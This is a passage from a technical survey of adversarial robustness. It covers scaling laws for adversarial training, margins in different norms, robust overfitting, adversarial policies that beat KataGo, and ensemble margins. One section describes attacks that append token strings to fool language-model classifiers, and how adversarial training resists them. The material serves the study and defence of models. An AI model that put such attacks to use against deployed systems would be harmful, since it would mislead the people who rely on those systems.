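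For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The leading RobustBench network has 366 million weights, but it also trained on 300 million synthetic images, which would raise the product to about 900 billion. The law does not imply that such training must fail, because it leaves out constant factors, applies only to functions that fit label noise, and bounds the slope over the whole input space rather than near the images. The relevant dimension of photographs is also probably much smaller than their number of pixel values. Having enough weights also does not guarantee smoothness, since ordinarily trained networks have very small margins.

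Wu and colleagues later removed the isoperimetry assumption. For any distribution of inputs within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). But n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, and 1.006 for 300 million such images, so this version has almost no practical consequence for image classifiers.

More and colleagues connect these results to the gap between robust error on training data and on new data. They measure error as the squared difference between output and label, and prove that

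gap ≥ σ² − (√R + L·ρ)²,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise, R the training error without attack, L the Lipschitz constant and ρ the attacker's ℓ2 budget. If σ² is 0.04, R is zero and L·ρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03. A smooth function that has memorised the training labels still has a low error near those examples when an attacker changes them, but its error on new data can't fall below the noise.

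They also show that requiring robustness leaves the n^(1/d) growth rate unchanged for the whole class of functions. Among functions with small error, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget. But the inequality gives no positive lower bound when labels have no noise. Most CIFAR-10 labels are clear, so label noise is unlikely to explain the 50-point gap between training and test images that Yang and colleagues measured.

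### What more data and computing power can achieve

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on model size and training data. In more than 230 runs, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators, whose quality they measured with FID, a score that compares the statistics of synthetic images with those of real ones. A perfect match scores 0, and the generators scored between 1.65 and 35.54.

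They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The loss is that of TRADES, so it combines performance with and without attack. B and E depend on the quality of the images. For perfect images, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, which is about 1.26 minus 0.75 times the loss.

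The exponents are small, so both terms shrink slowly. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Halving both takes roughly 370 times as much computation. Each update in adversarial training already takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mostly because of the ten PGD steps.

Bartoldson and colleagues used their formulas to choose better combinations of network size and training data. An earlier network with 267 million weights had reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same amount of computation, they trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%. Their largest network has 366 million weights and processed 500 million training samples, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It reached 73.71%, and RobustBench still ranked it first in April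 2026.

For that network, with synthetic images at an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70 and a robust accuracy of about 74%. Only 0.06 of this loss comes from the limited number of weights and 0.08 from the limited number of images. The remaining 0.56 would stay even with infinitely many of both, so robust accuracy would level off at about 84%. Perfect synthetic images would lower that remainder to 0.48 and raise the limit to about 90%.

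The ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond any trained network, and it depends on the formula. An alternative formula from the same study, which treats poor image quality differently, has a remainder of 0.52 for perfect images, which would put the ceiling at about 87% with the same conversion. Under either formula, greater size alone will not solve the problem. The researchers estimate that reaching about 90% would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023) had already reported smaller scaling experiments, which did not account for the quality of synthetic images.

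More data has also reduced the drop in clean accuracy but hasn't eliminated it. The record network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only about one percentage point below the ordinary network on RobustBench, but Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network at about 100%.

### When the change alters the true class

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. If a change of 8/255 turns a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of a dog, a network with a margin above 8/255 on the original must label the dog a horse. Such a network is excessively invariant because its label stays the same when the correct answer changes, so a smaller margin would be better for that image.

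To find out how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack and asked three people to label the attacked versions. On average, the people labeled 64% of them correctly. If they had also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

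That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The three people were members of the research team, and they never labeled the 7,371 images. Their accuracy on the attacked versions was about 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that they mislabeled 11% to 15% of the originals. At least 30% of their errors would therefore have occurred without an attack, because some CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to recognize at 32 by 32 pixels. The attack was designed for one network, and attacks on a more robust network might fool people more easily, as they did in earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite.

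The researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly show the labeled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others were too ambiguous to recognise.

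These 280 images, nearly 3% of the test set, also limit what measurements of class separation can show. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart. But if people see a dog in an altered picture of a horse, then a picture of a dog exists within 8/255 of the original, even though the dataset doesn't contain it. The true classes can therefore be much closer together than the dataset's images of them.

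Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy 96.46%. The network's new score is probably too high, because the researchers removed only images that the network had misclassified. Even if an attacked image is invalid, a different change to the original photograph within the same budget might fool the network while people still see the correct class. Some of the 7,371 images counted as successes may also be cases of excessive invariance, where the network gave the original label to a picture that no longer fit it.

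The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. Adversarial training still labels this image "horse" and so rewards a margin that may be too large. The researchers suggest removing such images, but training generates new attacked images at every update, too many for people to inspect.

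## Which adversarial inputs does a large margin not stop?

An ℓ∞ margin above 8/255 does not guarantee resistance to an attacker who changes a few pixels by more than 8/255 or rotates the image by a few degrees. Each margin is also measured at a single input, so large margins on training images do not ensure large margins on new ones. For Go and text, there is no agreed definition of a small change.

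### From one norm to another

For a change δ to d values, the two most common norms are related by

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

If an image has an ℓ∞ margin of 0.031, the left-hand inequality guarantees an ℓ2 margin of at least 0.031, because a change with a smaller ℓ2 length can't move any single value by 0.031. The ℓ∞ margin doesn't guarantee a larger ℓ2 margin. If an attacker changes only one of the image's 3,072 values, by 0.032, the change has an ℓ2 length of 0.032 and is outside the guarantee. The usual ℓ2 budget, 0.5, is about 16 times as large. The same ℓ∞ margin does cover changes with an ℓ2 length of 1.7 if they are spread evenly across all the values.

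The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, differs even more from ℓ∞. The usual ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to turn twelve values from 0 to 1. Moving every value by 8/255 would require 96.

A classifier can have a large margin in one of these norms and a small margin in the other. The linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01 has an ℓ∞ margin of 0.033 at a score of 1. Its ℓ1 margin is the score divided by the largest weight, or 100. At the same score, a classifier with 25 weights of ±0.1 and zeros elsewhere has an ℓ∞ margin of 1/2.5 = 0.4, about twelve times as large, but its ℓ1 margin is only 1/0.1 = 10, which is below the usual budget. A classifier that relies on a few input values is better protected against small changes to every value but more vulnerable to large changes in those few. If training against ℓ∞ attacks makes deep networks rely on fewer values, they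 should be weak against ℓ1 attacks.

### Training for several norms at once

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, attacked a ResNet-18 adversarially trained for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, then trained it for three more epochs with several methods meant to cover all three norms. The last column shows union accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly under all three attacks.

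| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ training only | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| then MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| then E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

The original network's ℓ2 result is far better than the norm inequality guarantees. The inequality must hold even for networks that a change to one pixel value can fool, and for most images such a change evidently doesn't fool this network. But it has almost no ℓ1 robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks and reports that robust accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower on average than under ℓ∞ alone. For the ℓ∞-trained networks whose profiles it shows, the worst norm was always ℓ1.

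MSD, by Maini and colleagues, computes a step in each of the three norms (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) at every stage of the training attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This takes about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training. E-AT, Croce and Hein's method, takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training because it alternates between only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

The reason for leaving out ℓ2 is geometric. Suppose a linear classifier withstands every ℓ1 change up to 12 and every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255. Any mixture of two such changes, say 30% of one and 70% of the other, moves the score by the same mixture of their effects. If neither change can flip the decision, the mixture can't either. These mixtures include every change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.61, so the classifier also withstands the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For a classifier with a curved boundary, the same two guarantees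 ensure an ℓ2 margin of only about 0.22. Croce and Hein conjecture that deep networks behave roughly like the linear case, and the 68.1% in the table supports this.

Covering more norms lowered ℓ∞ robustness by about four points. Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to reduce this loss in *RAMP*. When the network still classifies an image correctly under one type of attack, their method pushes the network's output under a second type towards its output under the first. Fine-tuning larger networks this way reached a union accuracy of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

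Recent gains on harder datasets have been small. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that sends each input to one or more specialised subnetworks, and reports a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%.

### Rotations and patches

A rotation that a person barely notices can still be very large in all of these norms. Moving the edge between a black area and a white one by a single pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget. A 5-by-5-pixel patch can change 75 values completely, which gives it an ℓ1 size of 75 and an ℓ2 length of 8.7, both far beyond the usual budgets.

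Larger ℓ∞ margins can't stop all adversarial rotations. An ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, so no useful classifier can have margins above 0.5 on images of every class. One could instead define a margin in degrees, as the smallest rotation that changes the decision, but that margin would give no protection against pixel noise.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, lists rotations and patches among the changes available to real attackers. It cites Tramèr and Boneh, who found a trade-off between resistance to spatial changes and resistance to norm-bounded ones. Training for several norms seems to carry over to other attacks to some extent. Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 26.1% against a range of attacks not used in training, about half of their best result for the three norms.

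### Large margins on the training images only

Adversarial training can keep enlarging margins on the training images while the network becomes easier to attack on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide ResNet adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and reduced the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% under ten-step PGD at 8/255. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing.

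Clean accuracy gave no warning, since it rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. The same pattern appeared on other datasets:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting shows up only on images that the network has not trained on, so margins measured on training images, such as those Ding and colleagues reported for MMA, can't rule it out. A network that has learned to handle only a weak training attack has a different problem, which a stronger attack on the training images exposes.

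Stopping training early was the best simple remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of a smaller ResNet-18 that was most robust on them. Its robust accuracy on the test images was 53.1%, almost the same as that of the best version at any point in training (53.3%). Training to the end instead gave 51.2% with parts of the images masked, 50.9% with mixup and 44.8% with a penalty on large weights. Only combining early stopping with extra images labeled by another network did clearly better, at 59.8%.

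Larger networks overfitted too, but their best and final results both improved with size. Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress that researchers had credited to new methods. With the architecture and attack used for TRADES, plain adversarial training stopped at its best point reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES. (Rice and colleagues chose this stopping point on the test images, as they say the TRADES result also did.)

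### Losing positions in Go

Go has no equivalent of a slightly altered photograph, because a single stone can decide the game. Changing one stone may reverse the correct evaluation of a board, even though changing many may leave it the same. An attacker can also use legal moves alone to lead the opponent into positions that it misjudges.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to do this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but not see the weights.

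The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computation. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. Against the version with the rule, this adversary won all 1,048 games without search and 95.7% of games with 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It also won 72% of games against KataGo without the rule at 10 million visits.

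The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateur Go players. KataGo's average strength therefore did not predict its worst-case performance, much as clean accuracy does not predict margins. Accuracy and robustness need not conflict in Go either, because a perfect player would beat every adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training games. The researchers trained another version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new program with a vision transformer, an architecture without KataGo's convolutions. They then trained new adversaries against each.

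| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three adversaries still used ring-shaped groups. People can easily recognise the variations and find them no harder to defend against than the original. A different adversary got a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

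The defences worked against the attacks they had been trained on. After each of the nine rounds, the new version of the program beat the previous adversary in most games when the program had at least 16 visits. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many the program could learn from. The final version was harder to attack when it searched more. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program had 512 visits but 4% when it had 4,096.

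Tseng and colleagues had no norm for measuring changes to the input, so they needed other definitions of robustness. Under one, a program is robust if an adversary cannot provoke losing blunders that a human would not make. Another measures robustness by how much computation it takes to train a winning adversary. This second measure resembles a margin, but it measures the attacker's computation instead of changes to the input. Its value is not fixed, because a better training method can reduce the computation needed without any change to the program under attack.

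### Text and the distance between meanings

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace, add or delete tokens but can't change one by a small amount such as 0.03. The number of edits gives a distance between two texts, but it doesn't track how much the meaning changes. Adding the single word "not" to a film review can reverse its verdict, and a classifier that ignored the change would be excessively invariant. A paraphrase may replace nearly every word without changing the verdict.

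The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and successive layers combine these lists into a final representation of the whole text. A classifier built on this representation has a decision boundary in the space of these representations, so we can measure a text's margin as the distance from its representation to the boundary. The margin guarantees the same decision for every text whose representation is closer to the original text's than the boundary is, but it doesn't show which texts those are.

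Suppose the margin is 3 and we can prove that replacing any one word moves the representation by at most 1. The decision then survives any two replacements. If the attacker may add ten tokens, and each can move the representation by 1, the total movement can reach 10, and the margin no longer guarantees that the decision holds. The margin can also understate robustness, because the nearest boundary point may not correspond to any text.

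In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured resistance directly. They turned language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the text. The researchers designed two of the tasks so that this would not change the correct answer, and checked samples from the others. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly.

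Increasing model size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 more examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

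As with images, the protection depended on the kind of change used in training. It carried over well to a weaker attack that also added tokens at the end. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their resistance, while small models kept much less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no Pythia model of any size reliably resisted the attack on the spam task.

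The attacker also had an advantage in computation. For a model of a given size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse. They extrapolate from models of up to about 12 billion weights, however, and the defender's position was worse against attacks unlike those used in training.

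## Can a group of models have a larger margin than its members?

An ensemble combines the outputs of its member models into one decision, usually by counting votes or averaging logits. An attacker who fools one member may still fail to change the ensemble's decision, and then needs a larger change to the input. How much larger depends on how the outputs are combined and whether the same change fools several members.

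### Voting

Suppose three models vote on which of two classes an image belongs to. All three classify it correctly, with margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A change smaller than 0.5 can fool only the first model, and the other two outvote it, so the group's margin is at least 0.5. With any odd number of members, the group's margin is at least that of the median member, because more than half of the members have a margin at least that large. A member that misclassifies the unaltered image has a margin of zero. This result holds in every norm and for every kind of model. It also holds for more than two classes, since the members that the change doesn't fool still form a majority for the correct class.

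The best member alone would have a margin of 0.9, but it can differ from image to image and can't be reliably identified from the logits.

The group's margin exceeds the median of its members' margins when no change of that size fools a majority of them. Suppose the three models, with margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, are linear and their shortest paths to the decision boundary are at right angles. To fool the first two, an attacker has to move the input 0.2 along one path and 0.5 along the other, a total ℓ2 distance of √(0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.54. If no change fools both of them, the attacker has to fool the third model and one of the others, which takes a change of at least 0.9. Three identical copies of one model make the same mistakes, so their vote has the same margin as a single copy.

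Research on boosting, a family of methods for building ensembles, also uses the word "margin". *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) applies the idea to adversarial robustness. The boosting margin measures how strongly the weighted members favour the correct class, so it is closer to a logit margin than to a distance. For example, an ensemble of identical copies that all vote correctly has the largest possible boosting margin, even if the image is very close to the boundary they share.

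### Answering only when all members agree

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) also considers a group that answers only when all its members agree and otherwise refuses. If three models have margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, causing a wrong answer takes a change of at least 0.9, because all three must be fooled. A change of 0.2 is enough to fool the first model and force a refusal. Adding a member can only make wrong answers harder to cause and refusals easier.

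Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a refusal does. If a person can look at the refused images, an occasional refusal does little harm, although an attacker could force so many refusals that nobody could check them all. A system that has to act on every image benefits much less.

These rules also provide a simple way to certify a group. If one member has a certified radius of at least ε, no change within ε can produce a wrong unanimous answer. For a majority vote, more than half of the members need such a radius. Both tests can fail to certify robust groups because they don't account for members failing under different changes. Jonas and Evans found the majority test almost useless for larger groups. Their members were trained to resist attacks on only some of the ten MNIST digits. In one group of five, each member specialised in two digits, so a typical image probably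 had a certificate from only one member, when a majority required three.

### Averaging

Averaging logits guarantees less than voting. Within the smallest of the members' margins, every member still gives the correct class the highest logit, so the average does too. Beyond that distance there is no general guarantee. If the member with a margin of 0.2 has much larger logits than the others, it almost entirely determines the average, whereas a vote ignores the scale of the logits. Because logits have no fixed scale, *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) normalises the members' score margins before comparing them.

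Averaging can enlarge the margin considerably when the members' scores are comparable. Suppose k linear models for two classes all give an image the score s, and each has a gradient of ℓ2 length 1. Each model alone then has an ℓ2 margin of s. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between any two gradients, so ρ is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The average score is still s, but the average gradient is shorter than 1 unless all the gradients point the same way. Its squared length is the sum of all k² products between pairs of gradients, divided by k². The k products of a gradient with itself are 1, and the other k(k − 1) are ρ, so

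(length of the average gradient)² = [k + k(k − 1)ρ] / k² = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The margin is the score divided by the length of the gradient. Averaging therefore multiplies it by

gain = 1 / √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| no limit | no limit | 1.41 | 1.05 |

If the members' gradients are at right angles to each other, a group of four models has twice the margin of a single model, and a group of a hundred would have ten times the margin. If the gradients have a pairwise cosine similarity of ρ, the gain approaches 1/√ρ as models are added, so at ρ = 0.5 no number of models can enlarge the margin by more than a factor of 1.41. The gain is limited because the part of the gradient that all members share does not cancel, and an attacker can always use it. After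 the first few models, finding less similar ones therefore matters more than adding more.

If ρ is negative, the formula gives even larger gains. When two models have opposite gradients, the gradients cancel, and no change to the image can alter the models' average score. The average is therefore the same for every input and can't be used to classify anything.

The formula is exact only for linear models. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which rates ensembles by the diversity of their gradients, explicitly makes a similar assumption that a small change to the input lowers a member's confidence exactly when the change points against the gradient. This needs to hold only for most inputs and reasonable perturbations, but the earlier examples of curvature and saturation show how it can fail.

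### The gain can disappear in ℓ∞

Suppose four linear models each use a different quarter of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, with weights of ±0.01. Their gradients are at right angles because the models share no values. At a score of 1, each model has an ℓ2 margin of 3.6. The ℓ1 norm of its weights is 7.68, so its ℓ∞ margin is 1/7.68, or 0.13. The average of the four models has weights of ±0.0025 on all 3,072 values. Its ℓ2 margin is 7.2, twice as large, as the formula predicts. But the ℓ1 norm of its weights is still 7.68, so its ℓ∞ margin is still 0.13.

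An ℓ2 attacker must divide a limited perturbation length among the four models, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel value by the full ε and so attack all four at full strength. In general, averaging models that read disjoint pixels does not increase the ℓ∞ margin if their scores are equal and their gradients have equal ℓ1 norms. Voting gives an ℓ∞ margin no larger than the median of the members' margins, because the attacker can fool each member of a majority separately.

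A group can have a larger ℓ∞ margin than its members only if their gradients have opposite signs on some of the same input values. For example, two models might have weights of ±0.01 on all 3,072 values, with matching signs on exactly half of them. Their gradients are again at right angles, but half of the weights now cancel in the average. At equal scores, this doubles the ℓ∞ margin and increases the ℓ2 margin by a factor of 1.41. The cosine between two gradients therefore doesn't reliably predict the gain in ℓ∞.

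### Why members share weaknesses

Szegedy and colleagues found that the same changes to an input often cause different real networks to err, a property called transferability. According to the survey of earlier work in *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020), adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines.

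Ravikumar and colleagues measured the transfer of adversarial images between ten ResNet-18 networks that had ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and differed only in random seed. The table shows how often an adversarial image made for one network also fooled another, counting only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a change with a small ℓ2 norm, and it can also require the wrong class's logit to exceed every other logit by a chosen amount.

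| Attack | Average ℓ2 length | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, no lead required | 0.178 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.413 | 5.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, lead of 30 | 0.991 | 82.9% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 1.409 | 89.9% |

The shortest changes that fool one network rarely fool another, because they stop just beyond the first network's boundary and the other network's boundary is usually in a slightly different place. An ensemble of these networks could therefore have a somewhat larger margin than its members. But changes about five or six times as long as the shortest usually fool both networks. These are still shorter than typical PGD changes at the usual limit of 8/255, so small differences between boundaries provide little protection at that limit.

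One proposed cause of transfer is that the networks' decision boundaries lie close together. Ravikumar and colleagues cite work in which adversarial examples spanned a connected region of about 25 dimensions, much of which two models shared. Others objected that closeness is symmetric, while transfer often isn't. For example, 88% of Carlini–Wagner examples with a lead of 30 transferred from networks trained with the SGD algorithm to networks trained with the Adam algorithm, but only 15% transferred the other way.

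Much of this asymmetry may come from the scale of the logits. An average change of only 0.265 produced a lead of 30 in the Adam networks, compared with 0.991 in the SGD networks, so the attack tested much smaller changes in one direction than in the other. Under PGD, which used the same budget for both, the two rates were 92% and 95%. Scale doesn't explain every case, because images made for VGG networks, an older convolutional design, fooled ResNets more often than the reverse, even under PGD.

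Shared training data are another likely reason that one adversarial example can mislead several networks. Networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses such a feature misleads all of them. In the extreme case that Vardi and colleagues analysed, all the members misclassify an input moved far enough along a single vector, so neither voting nor averaging would help much.

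### What the theorems require

The transfer of adversarial examples between models with curved boundaries depends on more than the angle between their gradients. *TRS* (2021) shows that two boundaries can be arbitrarily close even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. For example, two boundaries could follow the same line in tiny zigzags, with one rising at 45 degrees wherever the other falls, so that a perturbation that crosses the line crosses both boundaries.

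*TRS* therefore also limits how fast the gradients can change. Its upper bound concerns an attacker who wants both models to choose a particular wrong class and may make a change of ℓ2 length ε:

probability of transfer ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²].

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on unaltered data, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen class. S is the largest cosine between the two models' loss gradients at any input, B is the largest length of a gradient, and β is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

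Suppose that both average losses are 0.2, ℓ_min is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.2. With gradients in the same direction (S = 1), the bound is 22%. With gradients at right angles (S = 0), it is 19%. If the gradients are also half as long, it falls to 14%. In this example, making each model less sensitive reduces the bound more than making the two gradients different. Whatever the other values, the term in S can't shrink by more than about 15% between S = 1 and S = 0.

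The paper's lower bound on transfer rises as the gradients become more similar, again assuming smooth models. Both bounds use the most extreme cosine over all inputs, which nobody can measure for a real image network. A standard ReLU network also violates the smoothness assumption, because its gradient can jump when a unit switches on. The resulting training method penalises similar gradients and large ones. It uses the absolute value of the cosine, so that training does not reward models for having opposite gradients.

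Several of the same researchers analysed the group's decision directly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, consider weighted averages of the members' class probabilities. For equal weights, let s be the average gap between the correct class and a rival, and let G be the ℓ2 length of the average gradient of that gap. If the gradient of each member's probabilities changes at a rate of at most β, then the group withstands every change up to r if, for every rival,

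G ≤ s/r − βr,

and it can do so only if, for every rival,

G ≤ s/r + βr.

When β is zero, both conditions reduce to the linear formula, r ≤ s/G. With curvature, they give only a range for the margin. For example, with one rival, s = 0.6, G = 1 and β = 0.3, the margin is between 0.52 and 0.78.

Yang and colleagues conclude that diverse gradients and large confidence margins are necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble. The two have to be considered together, because diversifying the gradients helps little if the average gap shrinks just as much. But the inequalities only require G to be small compared with s. Identical members with short gradients can also satisfy them, so diversity is not strictly necessary. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shorter gradients would work too, but prefer diversity because shortening the gradients alone limits what a network can represent.

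They derive a guaranteed radius larger than r for a group of two members that each withstand changes up to r. If the members have equal gaps and no curvature, this radius matches the averaging formula for k = 2. They also prove that merging two groups with the same certified radius gives a strictly larger radius, provided the groups' combined gradients are nonzero and point in different directions. The increase may be tiny, as in the column for ρ = 0.9.

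Ordinary networks are not smooth enough for these results, so Yang and colleagues average each member's probabilities over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which limits β to 2/σ². Because s is at most 1, the first condition then cannot certify a radius above σ/√2, or 0.35 at σ = 0.5. In practice, they use the theorem to design a training method, and they certify the trained ensemble by randomised smoothing, which can certify much larger radii.

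Their measurements suggest how similar networks are without such training. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, a single smoothed CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 21.9%, and the average of three had 24.2%. Judging by the single network's accuracy at nearby radii, increasing every radius by 6% would produce about the same improvement. In the linear formula, three models with ρ of about 0.8 would give that increase in radius, and three with gradients at right angles would give a 73% increase. The comparison is crude because smoothed networks aren't linear.

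Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, prove a different kind of advantage. They study "ambiguous pairs", two inputs that lie very close together but belong to different classes. On such pairs, an ensemble of two networks has a lower expected error than a single network, whether it averages the outputs or takes the larger one for each class. The theorem makes these assumptions:

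- The networks are multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, and both their curvature and a quantity computed from their weights and activations are bounded.
- With a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one input of the pair correctly with a high score and wrongly gives the other input the same class with a lower score.
- Classes other than the correct one and the one chosen receive only small scores.

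The second assumption explains much of the result, because if correct answers have higher scores than mistakes, a network that is right tends to outweigh one that is wrong. An attacker can undo this by looking for inputs on which the mistakes have high scores. The theorem also compares average errors on a fixed set of inputs, rather than errors under the worst change within a budget, so it does not establish a larger margin. Deng and Mu list the restriction to two multilayer perceptrons as a limitation and are working on extending the theory.

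Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, look at ensembles from the attacker's side. An attacker who can't see the target network may craft an image against several substitute networks, in the hope that it also fools the target. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared loss, the average loss that an altered image causes across networks splits into two parts:

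average loss = loss of the average output + variance of the outputs.

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. If the correct label is +1 and four networks all output −0.5, the average squared loss is 2.25. If two output −1 and two output 0, the average output is still −0.5, but the average loss is 2.5, and the extra 0.25 is the variance of the outputs. Yao and colleagues define transferability error as the difference between this average loss and the highest average loss that any permitted change to the input could cause. Strong and diverse substitutes reduce this error, though an attacker can't maximise both parts at once.

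The same identity applies to a defending ensemble. The loss of its averaged output equals the average loss of its members minus the variance, so disagreement helps the defender if the members' losses stay the same. The identity is exact for squared loss, and Yao and colleagues prove a similar one for a loss used with several classes. But an attacker can look for an input on which the members make the same mistake and the variance is small. The identity doesn't show how much disagreement is left after such an attack.

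### An ensemble is also one network

An average of ten networks is also a network, whose last layer computes the average. Jonas and Evans rely on this when they certify averaging ensembles with methods designed for single networks. A white-box attacker can also compute the gradient of the average and run PGD on the whole ensemble. The attacker doesn't need a change that fools one member to transfer to the others, so low transfer rates between members are only indirect evidence that the group has a large margin.

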